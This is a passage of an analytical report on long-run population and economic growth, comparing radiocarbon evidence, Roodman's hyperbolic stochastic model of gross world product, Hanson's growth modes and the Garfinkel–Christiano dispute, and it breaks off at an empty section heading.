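*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) estimates long-term population growth by summing 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado and correcting for lost material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction, the estimated rate was 0.053%. Over shorter periods, growth and decline were often more than ten times as fast, and simulations showed that many of these swings were too large to be artifacts of sampling or calibration.

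At 0.041% a year, a population grows about eighteenfold in 7,000 years. If it had followed the growth equation on its own, with B at 1, its growth rate would also have risen eighteenfold. With B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, the rate would have risen nearly fivefold. The population curve looks roughly straight on a logarithmic plot, which counts against strong acceleration in that region. This evidence is not decisive, because Zahid and colleagues chose the 7,000 years in which growth looked exponential, leaving out a later levelling-off and decline, and did not fit an accelerating curve for comparison.

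More surprisingly, they found that European societies that farmed or were starting to farm had grown at about the same long-run rate as the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado. Published estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole were similar. They also calculated a growth rate of 0.043% from a set of world population estimates and treated this as an independent check. The check is weak because those estimates come from the kind of literature described in the previous section and have a stated error of 100%.

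Other work does find that farming sped up population growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found faster growth after farming arrived, both in radiocarbon dates and in the share of young people among cemetery skeletons, which reflects birth rates. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable shift in the growth rate to about a century after rice farming began. These results are compatible with an unchanged long-run average growth rate if the rise was temporary. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would have sustained growth of 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would have doubled that rate. If farming raised births by about two per woman, as some cemetery studies suggest, deaths must soon have risen almost as much.

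This low average also hides large short-term swings in forager populations. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out that most foraging peoples studied by anthropologists grew by 1% to 3% a year. At those rates, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show how both figures can be right, because crashes interrupted growth of 1% to 3% a year. When they simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drew 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it, the summed curve showed the long-run average growth but not the swings.

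That average is arguably the more useful quantity for studying technological capacity, since it reflects how many people a region could support. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that for foragers this limit depended on how productive the environment was. If so, a rising curve could result from a better climate without any improvement in technology.

### Separating innovation from climate

Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, tried to tell the two apart in Central West Argentina. In their model, the growth rate falls as a population approaches the limit of its resources:

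growth rate = r − S × p / K

where p is population, r the maximum growth rate, S the cost of living together in larger groups and K the productivity of resources. When growth falls below a threshold, people notice the pressure and adopt a new way of producing food, if one is available. K rises, growth recovers, and the cycle begins again. Repeated innovation can keep a population expanding for thousands of years, but the growth rate never exceeds r. Long expansion therefore does not require acceleration.

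The region has three neighbouring areas with similarly dry climates but different histories. People in the north took up maize and later built pit houses and storage pits. People in the centre also ate maize but left little sign of permanent settlement, and those in the south remained foragers. As the model predicts, the north had the longest population expansion, which began about 2,950 years ago and lasted 990 years. In the centre and south, the population grew in brief bursts between long periods when it fluctuated around a stable level.

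Freeman and colleagues then estimated how rainfall had affected the number of dates before each area's first burst and projected the relationship forward. After that burst, the curves ran about 560% above the projection in the north and centre and 95% above it in the south, so rainfall alone doesn't explain the growth. But the researchers attribute everything that rainfall fails to predict to innovation, and some of it could come from migration or changes in what archaeologists chose to date. Chemical traces in human bones show that people in the north and centre ate more maize as their numbers rose, which supports the role of food. Maize consumption seems to have been similar in those two areas, so the researchers suspect that the north's longer expansion was partly due to social organisation.

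### From regions to the world

Adding such regional curves together does not give world population, because their heights are in arbitrary units. A region may have many dates because many people lived there or because many archaeologists worked there. The main upward shifts in Lima's data also came at very different times, from over 10,000 years ago in the Middle East to 2,300 years ago in Australia. Growth in the world total could have sped up as more regions went through these shifts, even if no region's own long-run growth rate rose.

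Genetic studies might in principle fill the gap, because the variation among living people preserves traces of past population size. Zahid and colleagues report that such studies have so far given contradictory results on whether farming accelerated growth, with some placing the main expansions before farming began. The methods are also too coarse to trace a changing growth rate. *Agriculture driving male expansion in Neolithic Time* (2013) used population estimates 300 to 800 years apart and calculated growth rates assuming exponential growth.

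The radiocarbon record implies long-run growth of about 0.04% a year, roughly a twentieth of today's rate, so growth must have sped up at some point. The timing is much less clear, because radiocarbon dates become scarcer in the last couple of thousand years, just as the historical estimates start to improve. Garfinkel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have drawn different conclusions from such data. Economists who want a continuous global series still have to build it from the older population guesses.

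## Gross world product since 10,000 BCE and Roodman's random-growth model

Gross world product (GWP) is a broader measure than population, but economists have had to calculate its value for most of history from the same population guesses. David Roodman fitted the most careful model of accelerating growth to a series of such estimates. His equation follows the twelve thousand years of estimates fairly closely and predicts infinite output around 2047. It also implies growth of about 7% a year in 2019, when the world economy actually grew 2.9%.

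### Estimating output without accounts

Governments began compiling national accounts only in the twentieth century. For earlier periods, economic historians estimate gross world product by multiplying population by estimated average output per person. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people at $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars. The economic historian Angus Maddison had used $400 as the income needed for bare subsistence.

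Only Maddison and the economist Bradford De Long have estimated world output over the long run with something close to the best available techniques, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for several later dates. Roodman used these figures, but for 18 of the 21 dates in his series between 10,000 BCE and 1400, he interpolated income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls slightly across the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer.

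| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, relied on population even more heavily. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed the same relationship held before 1820 and used it to calculate income from Kremer's population figures. In his series, faster population growth therefore raises output twice, once through the number of people and again through their supposed income.

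The two methods can give very different estimates. Between 1000 and 1300, Roodman's series shows world output rising by 65%, while De Long's shows it falling by 9%. Population grew by the same amount in both series, but it had stopped growing by 1300, so De Long's formula gave a low income for that year.

That comparison uses De Long's series without his adjustment for new products. His preferred version quadruples the factor by which income per person has grown since 1800, because he estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes to things that did not exist then. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two centuries and makes the modern acceleration look sharper. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody has measured.

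Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population in Roodman's series multiplied by 260 and income per person by only 1.8. The GWP series for this period therefore mostly reflects population, so it can't independently confirm that growth accelerated. It uses the early population figures that Garfinkel criticised, which make GWP roughly double every thousand years from 4000 to 1000 BCE. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, he got an acceleration exponent (B) of 0.56, almost the same as for GWP. De Long noted that the published population estimates mostly agreed, but said this did not mean that they were correct, "just that they are the same".

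After 1820 the output series contains much more new information. Population has since multiplied by about 7 and income per person by nearly 14.

### Revisions to Maddison's figures

Maddison died in 2010, and other researchers have continued his work as the Maddison Project. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) describes its latest update. The update keeps Maddison's 1990 price comparisons between countries as its foundation, but adds comparisons from 2011 for the years after 1990, and one between the United States and Britain in 1909 to improve the earlier figures. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) reports that the database now has income estimates for 13 countries going back centuries before the industrial revolution. These estimates show early growth in some places, but the world economy as a whole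 began to accelerate only after 1820.

The update's regional estimates start in 1820, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024), so it does not provide a new world total for the distant past. Our World in Data extends its own world series to earlier centuries using growth rates from Maddison's database.

Newer work on Europe suggests that growth there sped up more gradually than Maddison thought. Felice's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* puts European income per person above $1,000 in 1500, compared with Maddison's $771. If the figure for 1800 stays the same, this raises estimated growth in the late Middle Ages and lowers it between 1500 and 1800 by nearly 0.1 percentage points a year. That reduction is large compared with the 0.2% a year that Maddison had at one point assumed for Western Europe in that period.

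### Why random shocks have to carry forward

If growth is hyperbolic, a disaster that destroys a fifth of world output also slows the growth of what remains. With B at 0.55, the growth rate falls by about 12%, and the time left before output reaches infinity lengthens by about 13%, for example from 1,000 years to 1,130.

Good luck also compounds. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy is larger and grows faster from then on. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE.

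Earlier researchers did not fully model how random shocks affect later growth. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a smooth curve and treated each estimate's distance from it as a separate error. Kremer's regression improved on this by predicting growth in each period from the population at the start. But it added a single random error to each period's growth rate, without working out how a shock early in a period would change growth during the rest of it. This matters for data as uneven as Roodman's, in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

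Roodman's solution was to let a small shock arrive at every moment and to calculate how all these shocks build up. He used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that financial economists use to model share prices. His equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

where Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The part with s is the growth equation from the start of this report. The part with δ allows for constant decay, as when people forget skills or tools wear out. In the last part, dW is a random shock that averages zero, and σ sets how large such shocks tend to be.

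In the simple version of the equation, without decay or shocks, Y^(−B) equals s × B times the number of years left before Y becomes infinite, so it falls steadily to zero. In Roodman's version, Y^(−B) still tends to fall, but shocks push it up and down along the way. He chose the form of the random term so that Y^(−B) would follow a process that the mathematician William Feller had solved in 1951. Feller's solution gave Roodman an exact formula for the probability of any level of GWP at any later date.

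The drawback is that B now controls both average growth and the size of the shocks. With Roodman's fitted constants, random shocks would typically move annual growth by about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and by about 10 percentage points in 2019. Actual annual world growth stayed between 2.9% and 4.3% from 2011 to 2019. Roodman acknowledges that the inflexible random term may make the model overstate or understate the role of chance in economic history.

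### The fit and the date of infinity

For each estimate of GWP, the equation gives a probability for every possible value at the next date. Roodman looked for the constants that made the actual sequence of estimates most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. He gave the oldest estimates about a third as much weight as modern ones.

Roodman preferred to start his data in 10,000 BCE, well after language evolved, because language had changed how inventions spread. For the years after 1950, he preferred to use one figure per decade, plus 2019, because annual figures include recessions and recoveries that his equation does not describe. These choices left 35 observations.

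| Data used | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

In the preferred version, B has a standard error of 0.05, and the median date has a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. Starting from the GWP of 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. All these figures assume that the equation is right. Any reasonable doubt about that is far larger than 1 in 10^69, so we can learn almost nothing about the actual economy from that probability.

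The actual series lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The data also decisively reject constant exponential growth, but that test compared Roodman's equation only with a single average growth rate for all twelve thousand years, which hardly anyone believes in. It did not test a model with a few long periods, each with its own roughly constant growth rate.

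AI Impacts had earlier seen a similar pattern in De Long's series, with an exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. This only weakly corroborates Roodman's finding, because his series and De Long's share most of their early population figures.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures could have produced the result. When he cut GWP in 10,000 BCE by about 63%, with progressively smaller cuts for later dates, the median date moved to 2050. When he raised the early figures by the same factors, it moved to 2043. The date is therefore not very sensitive to the overall level of early output. However, he moved all the early estimates in the same direction each time, so he didn't test the effect of a different pattern of rises and falls in output.

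The choice of final year makes a bigger difference. When fitted to the same series only up to 2000, the model gives a median date of 2031 for gross world product reaching infinity. Adding the next 19 years of data moves that date 16 years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median date is 2022, which has already passed.

The model also works poorly on the much longer series. When fitted to data from 1 million BCE, with annual figures after 1950, it implies that early humans had a 98% chance of never reaching an economic explosion. Roodman suggests that we may live in one of the rare lucky histories, since nobody in the others would be around to write about economic growth. He is also sure that the model is incomplete. It has no separate variable for income per person, so it cannot represent population growth keeping income near subsistence for thousands of years.

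That omission is obvious when he fits the equation to income per person alone. The median simulated history then explodes before 6600 BCE.

### Errors that come in runs

To test whether the industrial revolution broke with earlier history, Roodman refitted the model using only the estimates up to 1700 and simulated many paths from then to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated this for other dates, each time using all the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the beginning of industrial growth. The four observations from 1990 onwards were all low relative to the simulations.

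If a model is accurate, one result in ten should fall above its 90th percentile. The probability that the results for three particular dates in a row all fall there is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 dates Roodman tested is about 1%.

These runs are evidence against the model's central assumption that, once we know the economy's current size, its past doesn't help predict its growth. If that were true, a surprisingly high result in 1820 would make a surprisingly high result in 1870 no more or less likely. The errors suggest that something other than size affected growth for decades at a time. Possible causes include the spread of factories in the nineteenth century and falling birth rates more recently. In a test on his preferred fit, Roodman rejected the hypothesis that successive errors were unrelated (p = 0.007).

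Clustering also makes the stated uncertainty too small. Observations with correlated errors contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real margin around 2047 should be wider than 16 years. A forecast from 2019 also starts in the middle of a run of low results, but the model does not account for that and returns immediately to the growth rate it associates with an economy of that size.

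The next table compares actual growth in each period of Roodman's series with the rate his fitted equation gives, without shocks, for the economy's size at the start of that period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
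| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

World economic growth was well above the equation's rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth then slowed, but the equation's rate kept rising because the economy was still getting larger, and it passed the actual rate in the 1980s. As with the 1960 population equation, a good match to the level of the series hid the end of the acceleration. The turning point for output came in the 1960s, at about the same time as for population.

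Growth has not caught up with the model's prediction since. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*. If output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, Roodman's equation would now give a growth rate of about 8%.

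This gap also explains why 2047 is so close. The model derives the date from the size of the economy, which it converts into a growth rate much higher than the actual one. With the actual rate of 3.1% and B still at 0.55, the formula for the time left puts infinite output about 58 years away, in the 2080s. Even that assumes growth will start accelerating again immediately.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

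Roodman set out to challenge a common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up with richer ones. That expectation is based on a detailed look at the current situation, and he wanted to compare it with how often growth rates had changed over a much longer period. He does not predict that anything will happen in 2047.

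Roodman thinks the infinity shows that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. A disturbance that makes such an economy larger or smaller also changes its later growth, so the effect builds up instead of fading. He thinks the result could be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, or a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. When he added natural resources that growth used up to a model with several inputs, the model could produce an explosion followed by a collapse.

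The case for instability is weaker than the case for past acceleration. Roodman estimated B from the data and could have found a value of zero, so the positive result is evidence that larger economies have tended to grow faster, to the extent that the early figures can be trusted. But once B is above zero, his single-variable equation can only produce explosion or decay. It can't describe an economy that accelerates for a few centuries and then settles into steady growth, because its constants stay the same for all twelve thousand years. The low results since 1990 are what one would expect if those constants had changed.

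Roodman accepts that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and says it is hard to know whether this one is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

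## Continuous acceleration or a few step changes: the dispute over the same data

World growth has slowed since the 1960s, but writers still disagree about how it sped up before then. Some think growth rates rose with the size of the population or economy throughout the farming era, and that the industrial revolution was the steep part of a long curve. Others think growth stayed slow for millennia until something changed in the few centuries around the industrial revolution. Both sides use much the same population guesses, which are too poor to settle the question, so much of the argument is about what to believe without better data.

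### Hanson's sum of exponentials

Hanson's growth modes are the best-known version of the second view. He modelled world output as

output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

where t is time in years. Each term is one mode, with a starting size c and a fixed doubling time D. As in the two-sector example earlier, the total accelerates while one mode takes over from another and otherwise grows at a nearly constant rate.

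In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson fitted this equation to 54 estimates of world output, choosing the constants that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Most of the estimates were De Long's. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

The best fit needed four modes, one of which had no obvious meaning. Its 58-year doubling time seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. Hanson therefore tried a second version, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

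output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger value makes the changeover more sudden, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. The fitted values of a were 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-mode sum (years) | Became largest | Doubling time, three-mode version (years) | Became largest |
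|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 224,000 | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

Summaries often round these to about 250,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 for industry, which leaves out the awkward fourth mode.

The four-mode sum had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has at most three. Five extra constants would not explain such a large improvement if the 54 errors were independent, but Hanson noticed that the errors came in waves lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. The hyperbola also lacked the random shocks in Roodman's model.

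A better argument for the modes is that they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. Hanson does not report a test like this for the hyperbola.

Neither version of the step model has done as well since. The three-mode version gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, which implies growth that year of nearly 6%, halfway between their rates, and still rising. The four-mode version implies 4.7%. Actual growth has been about 4%, even with the allowance for new products in De Long's preferred series. The slowdown is therefore a problem for the step model too, though a smaller one than for Roodman's equation.

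The model also rests on only two changes of mode in two million years, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains, as Hanson does. Three population figures more or less determine the doubling time for hunting. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million implies a doubling time of about 221,000 years, and growth from half a million to 4 million by 10,000 BCE implies about 247,000. This looks like steady exponential growth, but there are no data for the 740,000 years between the last two figures.

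Roodman's more basic objection is that, read literally, the sum of exponentials implies that farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors, each growing at its own fixed rate but still too small to measure. Growth would then depend on the date rather than on the state of the economy. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is more plausible, but it makes acceleration depend on size again, as the hyperbolic view does.

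### Garfinkel's regressions

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel compares a long hyperbolic trend with a single change in how growth worked, spread over the centuries around the industrial revolution. He points out that Kremer's regression can't distinguish between the two. A population that did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year would also give an acceleration exponent (B) clearly above zero.

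A fairer test fits the growth equation using only earlier data. Garfinkel did this with population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later dates one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The result depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel weighted the periods by length, B was significantly above zero for most end dates, mainly because of one observation, the average growth rate from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Farming began during those years, and Hanson's model also has growth speeding up then. Without that observation, B was again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial revolution.

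These regressions are strong evidence against Kremer's B of about 1, at least for the period before 1700. They are much weaker evidence against Roodman's 0.55, which is just above the top of the interval. As with Kremer's regression, errors in the population figures could have made the estimate of B too low. Garfinkel gives the regressions little weight because he regards many of the figures as close to armchair guesses.

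### One uncertain number in the year 1

Any such test is highly sensitive to the estimate for 1 CE. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 450 million in 1500. The published estimates that the US Census Bureau collected for 1 CE range from 170 to 400 million, and whether growth sped up or slowed down depends on which one is used. The last column gives the B of a smooth curve through all three points.

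| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.030% | 0.117% | 0.55 |
| 170 | 0.037% | 0.065% | 0.22 |
| 243 | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 |
| 300 | 0.043% | 0.027% | −0.21 |
| 400 | 0.046% | 0.008% | −1.2 |

If the population in 1 CE was 170 million, growth speeds up by about three-quarters after that date, but if it was 300 million, growth slows by more than a third. Growth stays constant at 243 million, and this threshold moves only between about 203 and 274 million if the population in 10,000 BCE was between 1 and 10 million. All of those values are well within the published range. Christiano accepted this point in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, noting that a 1.5-fold error in the 1 CE figure would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration.

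The first row of the table is harder to reconcile with the hyperbolic view. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent implies a population of only 78 million in 1 CE, less than half the lowest published estimate. Population grew too slowly over the next 1,500 years to fit that curve. Roodman's model can accommodate this because it allows for large random shocks, but allowing for them also makes the model hard to test on a period with so few observations. Christiano reasonably concluded that discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and also one of the main pieces against it.

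### Christiano's case for continuous acceleration

If the early figures are nearly worthless, people have to rely on what seemed likely beforehand. Christiano thinks those prior expectations favour continuous acceleration. A model with three exponentials has more constants than Roodman's equation, so it should fit any data better, whether or not it is true. Even someone who thinks step changes in general are as likely as a smooth trend must divide that probability among all the possible dates and sizes of the steps. Christiano also suspects that people take the three-mode story seriously only because of a traditional belief in two great revolutions, which partly comes from the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

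Christiano's other main argument concerns the years since 1500, when the data are best. The growth rate rose over several centuries, and a simple switch from a farming rate to an industrial one fits that rise badly. Hanson's own results support this, since the four-mode sum needed an extra mode to describe this one transition.

How much these five centuries should count depends on what one thinks causes acceleration. Garfinkel's regression treats each period between estimates as an observation. Christiano instead thinks that growth tends to speed up after some number of doublings, so a period with more doublings contains more evidence. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about 8.1 times between 1500 and 2019. The last five centuries therefore contain more than half of the doublings, and on Christiano's view a few flat millennia before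 them matter much less.

Christiano also projected growth backwards. If the economy grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before the year 0. The arithmetic is right, but the period includes 1500 to 1700, when the disputed transition may already have begun. In a second calculation, Christiano stops in 1500 and assumes that output only doubled from the year 0. Projecting that rate backwards gives about a hundredfold growth, which he considers much more plausible. The same uncertainty about the year 1 therefore affects this argument.

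### Garfinkel's answers

Garfinkel replied that the step view does not require exponentials. He thought it more likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed under a rough ceiling, which rose when people changed how they produced things. Another possibility is that growth slowed within each era until a breakthrough restarted it. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) gives this some support. It reports that productivity rises by fixed amounts, as does Philippon's later paper with Jones and López-Salido, but adds that the size of those amounts occasionally changed in the distant past.

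A transition lasting several centuries could also produce the smooth rise after 1500. New methods reached different countries at different times, so there is no reason to expect the world total to look like the sum of two exponentials. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population in Europe and Asia during this period, which may have been a one-off event. The population figures are also imprecise. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

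This is a fair defence, but if a step can take 300 years and have any shape, it will fit almost any data from 1500 to 1800, so those data provide no support for it. Christiano similarly complained that each added qualification made the step view less informative about the future.

Garfinkel's positive case rests on how different farming and industrial economies were. Before industry, most production was agricultural and most energy came from plants, through muscles or firewood. Goods and news moved at the speed of animals or the wind, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because they would all have to change together. Garfinkel thought that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised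 English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal together made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

Modern evidence also suggests that barriers other than small size can hold growth back. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and population does not explain the difference. If bad institutions can slow one country this much, some other barrier could have slowed every country before 1700. But variation between countries does not rule out an effect of size on growth worldwide, because a country can benefit from inventions made elsewhere.

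The economic historian Anton Howes argued that each invention gives a limited boost, which ends once everyone who can use it has adopted it. Growth looks continuous when these boosts come close together, which makes the dispute look less sharp. The effect of an invention on total output also depends on the size of its sector, so a large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output in an economy that was mostly farming. Innovation could therefore have been speeding up for a long time before total output did.

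### Roodman's reply and the points each side conceded

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel's essay mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size (B = 1). Growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not show that growth was exponential.

Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified how errors arise. Without further assumptions, the claim that population followed an S-shaped curve plus an error fits any data, because the error can account for any difference. If the errors must be independent and average zero, data can contradict the claim. For example, if the curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 will all be positive. Roodman thought Kremer's regression was better by this standard than Garfinkel had allowed, because Kremer had at least checked the errors.

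The same standard counts against Roodman's own equation, because its errors come in runs. He acknowledged this in the exchange and said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he had not found a simple theory, expressed as equations linking the state of the economy to its growth, that would produce such episodes. Garfinkel pointed to several existing models that produce at least one, including models in which an industrial sector becomes worth using only after technology reaches a certain level.

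Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis and that switching between the two definitions had made parts of the essay confusing. He admitted that he had never said what would count as confirmation, and proposed as a test that B should not come out significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of shocks. By that test, his own interval of −0.2 to 0.5 is borderline.

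Christiano conceded that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use, that decades of slow growth had made stagnation more likely, and that the singularity dates from Roodman's model were not trustworthy. By the end, Garfinkel claimed only that a step change was at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth. They still disagreed mostly about whether a simple equation deserves more trust than historians' accounts of what changed.

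### English productivity before the industrial revolution

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their method relies on the fact that in a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers means lower wages:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

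Here α measures how steeply wages fall as population rises. The Black Death killed a large share of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s gives an estimate of α, about 0.7. Any later change in wages that population does not explain is then a change in productivity.

In 1630, England had almost the same population and real wages as in 1300. Productivity had therefore hardly changed in more than three centuries, although wages had risen and fallen sharply in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages predicted.

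| Period | Productivity growth per decade, simple model | Productivity growth per decade, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600–1810 | 4% | 2% |
| After 1810 | 19% | 5% |

The full model adds capital and allows land to become less important after 1760, as coal replaced energy sources that needed land. Much of the apparent jump in productivity after 1810 then disappears. Output still grew much faster, but partly because the shortage of land no longer held it back. A given percentage increase in land raised output by about half as much in 1860 as in 1760. This supports Garfinkel's view that the growth process changed, since a single equation with fixed constants can't represent such a shift.

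The dates are less decisive than they look, because Bouscasse and colleagues built breaks into the model. They fixed one at 1810 and estimated another from the data, restricting it to between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but the simple model gives only a 59% probability that the break came before 1640. The model could represent a smooth acceleration only as a series of steps.

An estimate of zero before 1600 also doesn't exclude slow growth. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade under this method, and the full model's range for England is −1% to 1%. Growth on a hyperbolic trend would have been almost undetectable at that stage.

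Other English series give different results. Stephen Broadberry and coauthors (2015) found slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270 onward. This can be consistent with stagnant productivity, because survivors of the Black Death had more land each and so produced more per person without better technology. Gregory Clark's estimates are harder to reconcile. In his series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. If economists disagree this much about England, a world series for the same centuries is weak evidence.

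England was also a very small part of the world. Its productivity could have stagnated while other regions improved, and an early rise there would have had little effect on world growth until the new methods spread.

### Population growth in China and Europe

China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain when industrialisation began, so if larger populations produce more ideas and faster growth, Britain was a surprising place for it to start. Christiano regarded this as noise, because the shocks in models like Roodman's can shift events by around 500 years, and on that scale it matters little whether Europe or China came first. He thought that China would probably have industrialised within several centuries anyway. Most economic historians whom Garfinkel had read saw no sign that it would.

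China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, according to the figures Christiano used. Garfinkel attributed most of this apparent acceleration to American crops, which could grow on land unsuitable for rice or wheat, and to expanding markets. He cited one set of estimates in which China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and real income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge sounded temporary. The case shows that population, the usual stand-in for technological capacity, can rise quickly with little innovation in industry.

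Christiano cited growth in Europe's population of about 60% from the year 0 to 1000, 60% from 1000 to 1500, and 60% from 1500 to 1700. The annual rates would be about 0.05%, 0.09%, and 0.24%. Garfinkel replied that such surges had happened before. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. That growth, about 0.35% a year, was faster than Europe's five centuries later, but it did not last.

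Christiano thought the Chinese population series was the only data set in Garfinkel's essay that could provide evidence by itself. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a series of exponentials, if both allowed for shocks and measurement errors. Neither of them ran that comparison.

### Naudé's hard steps

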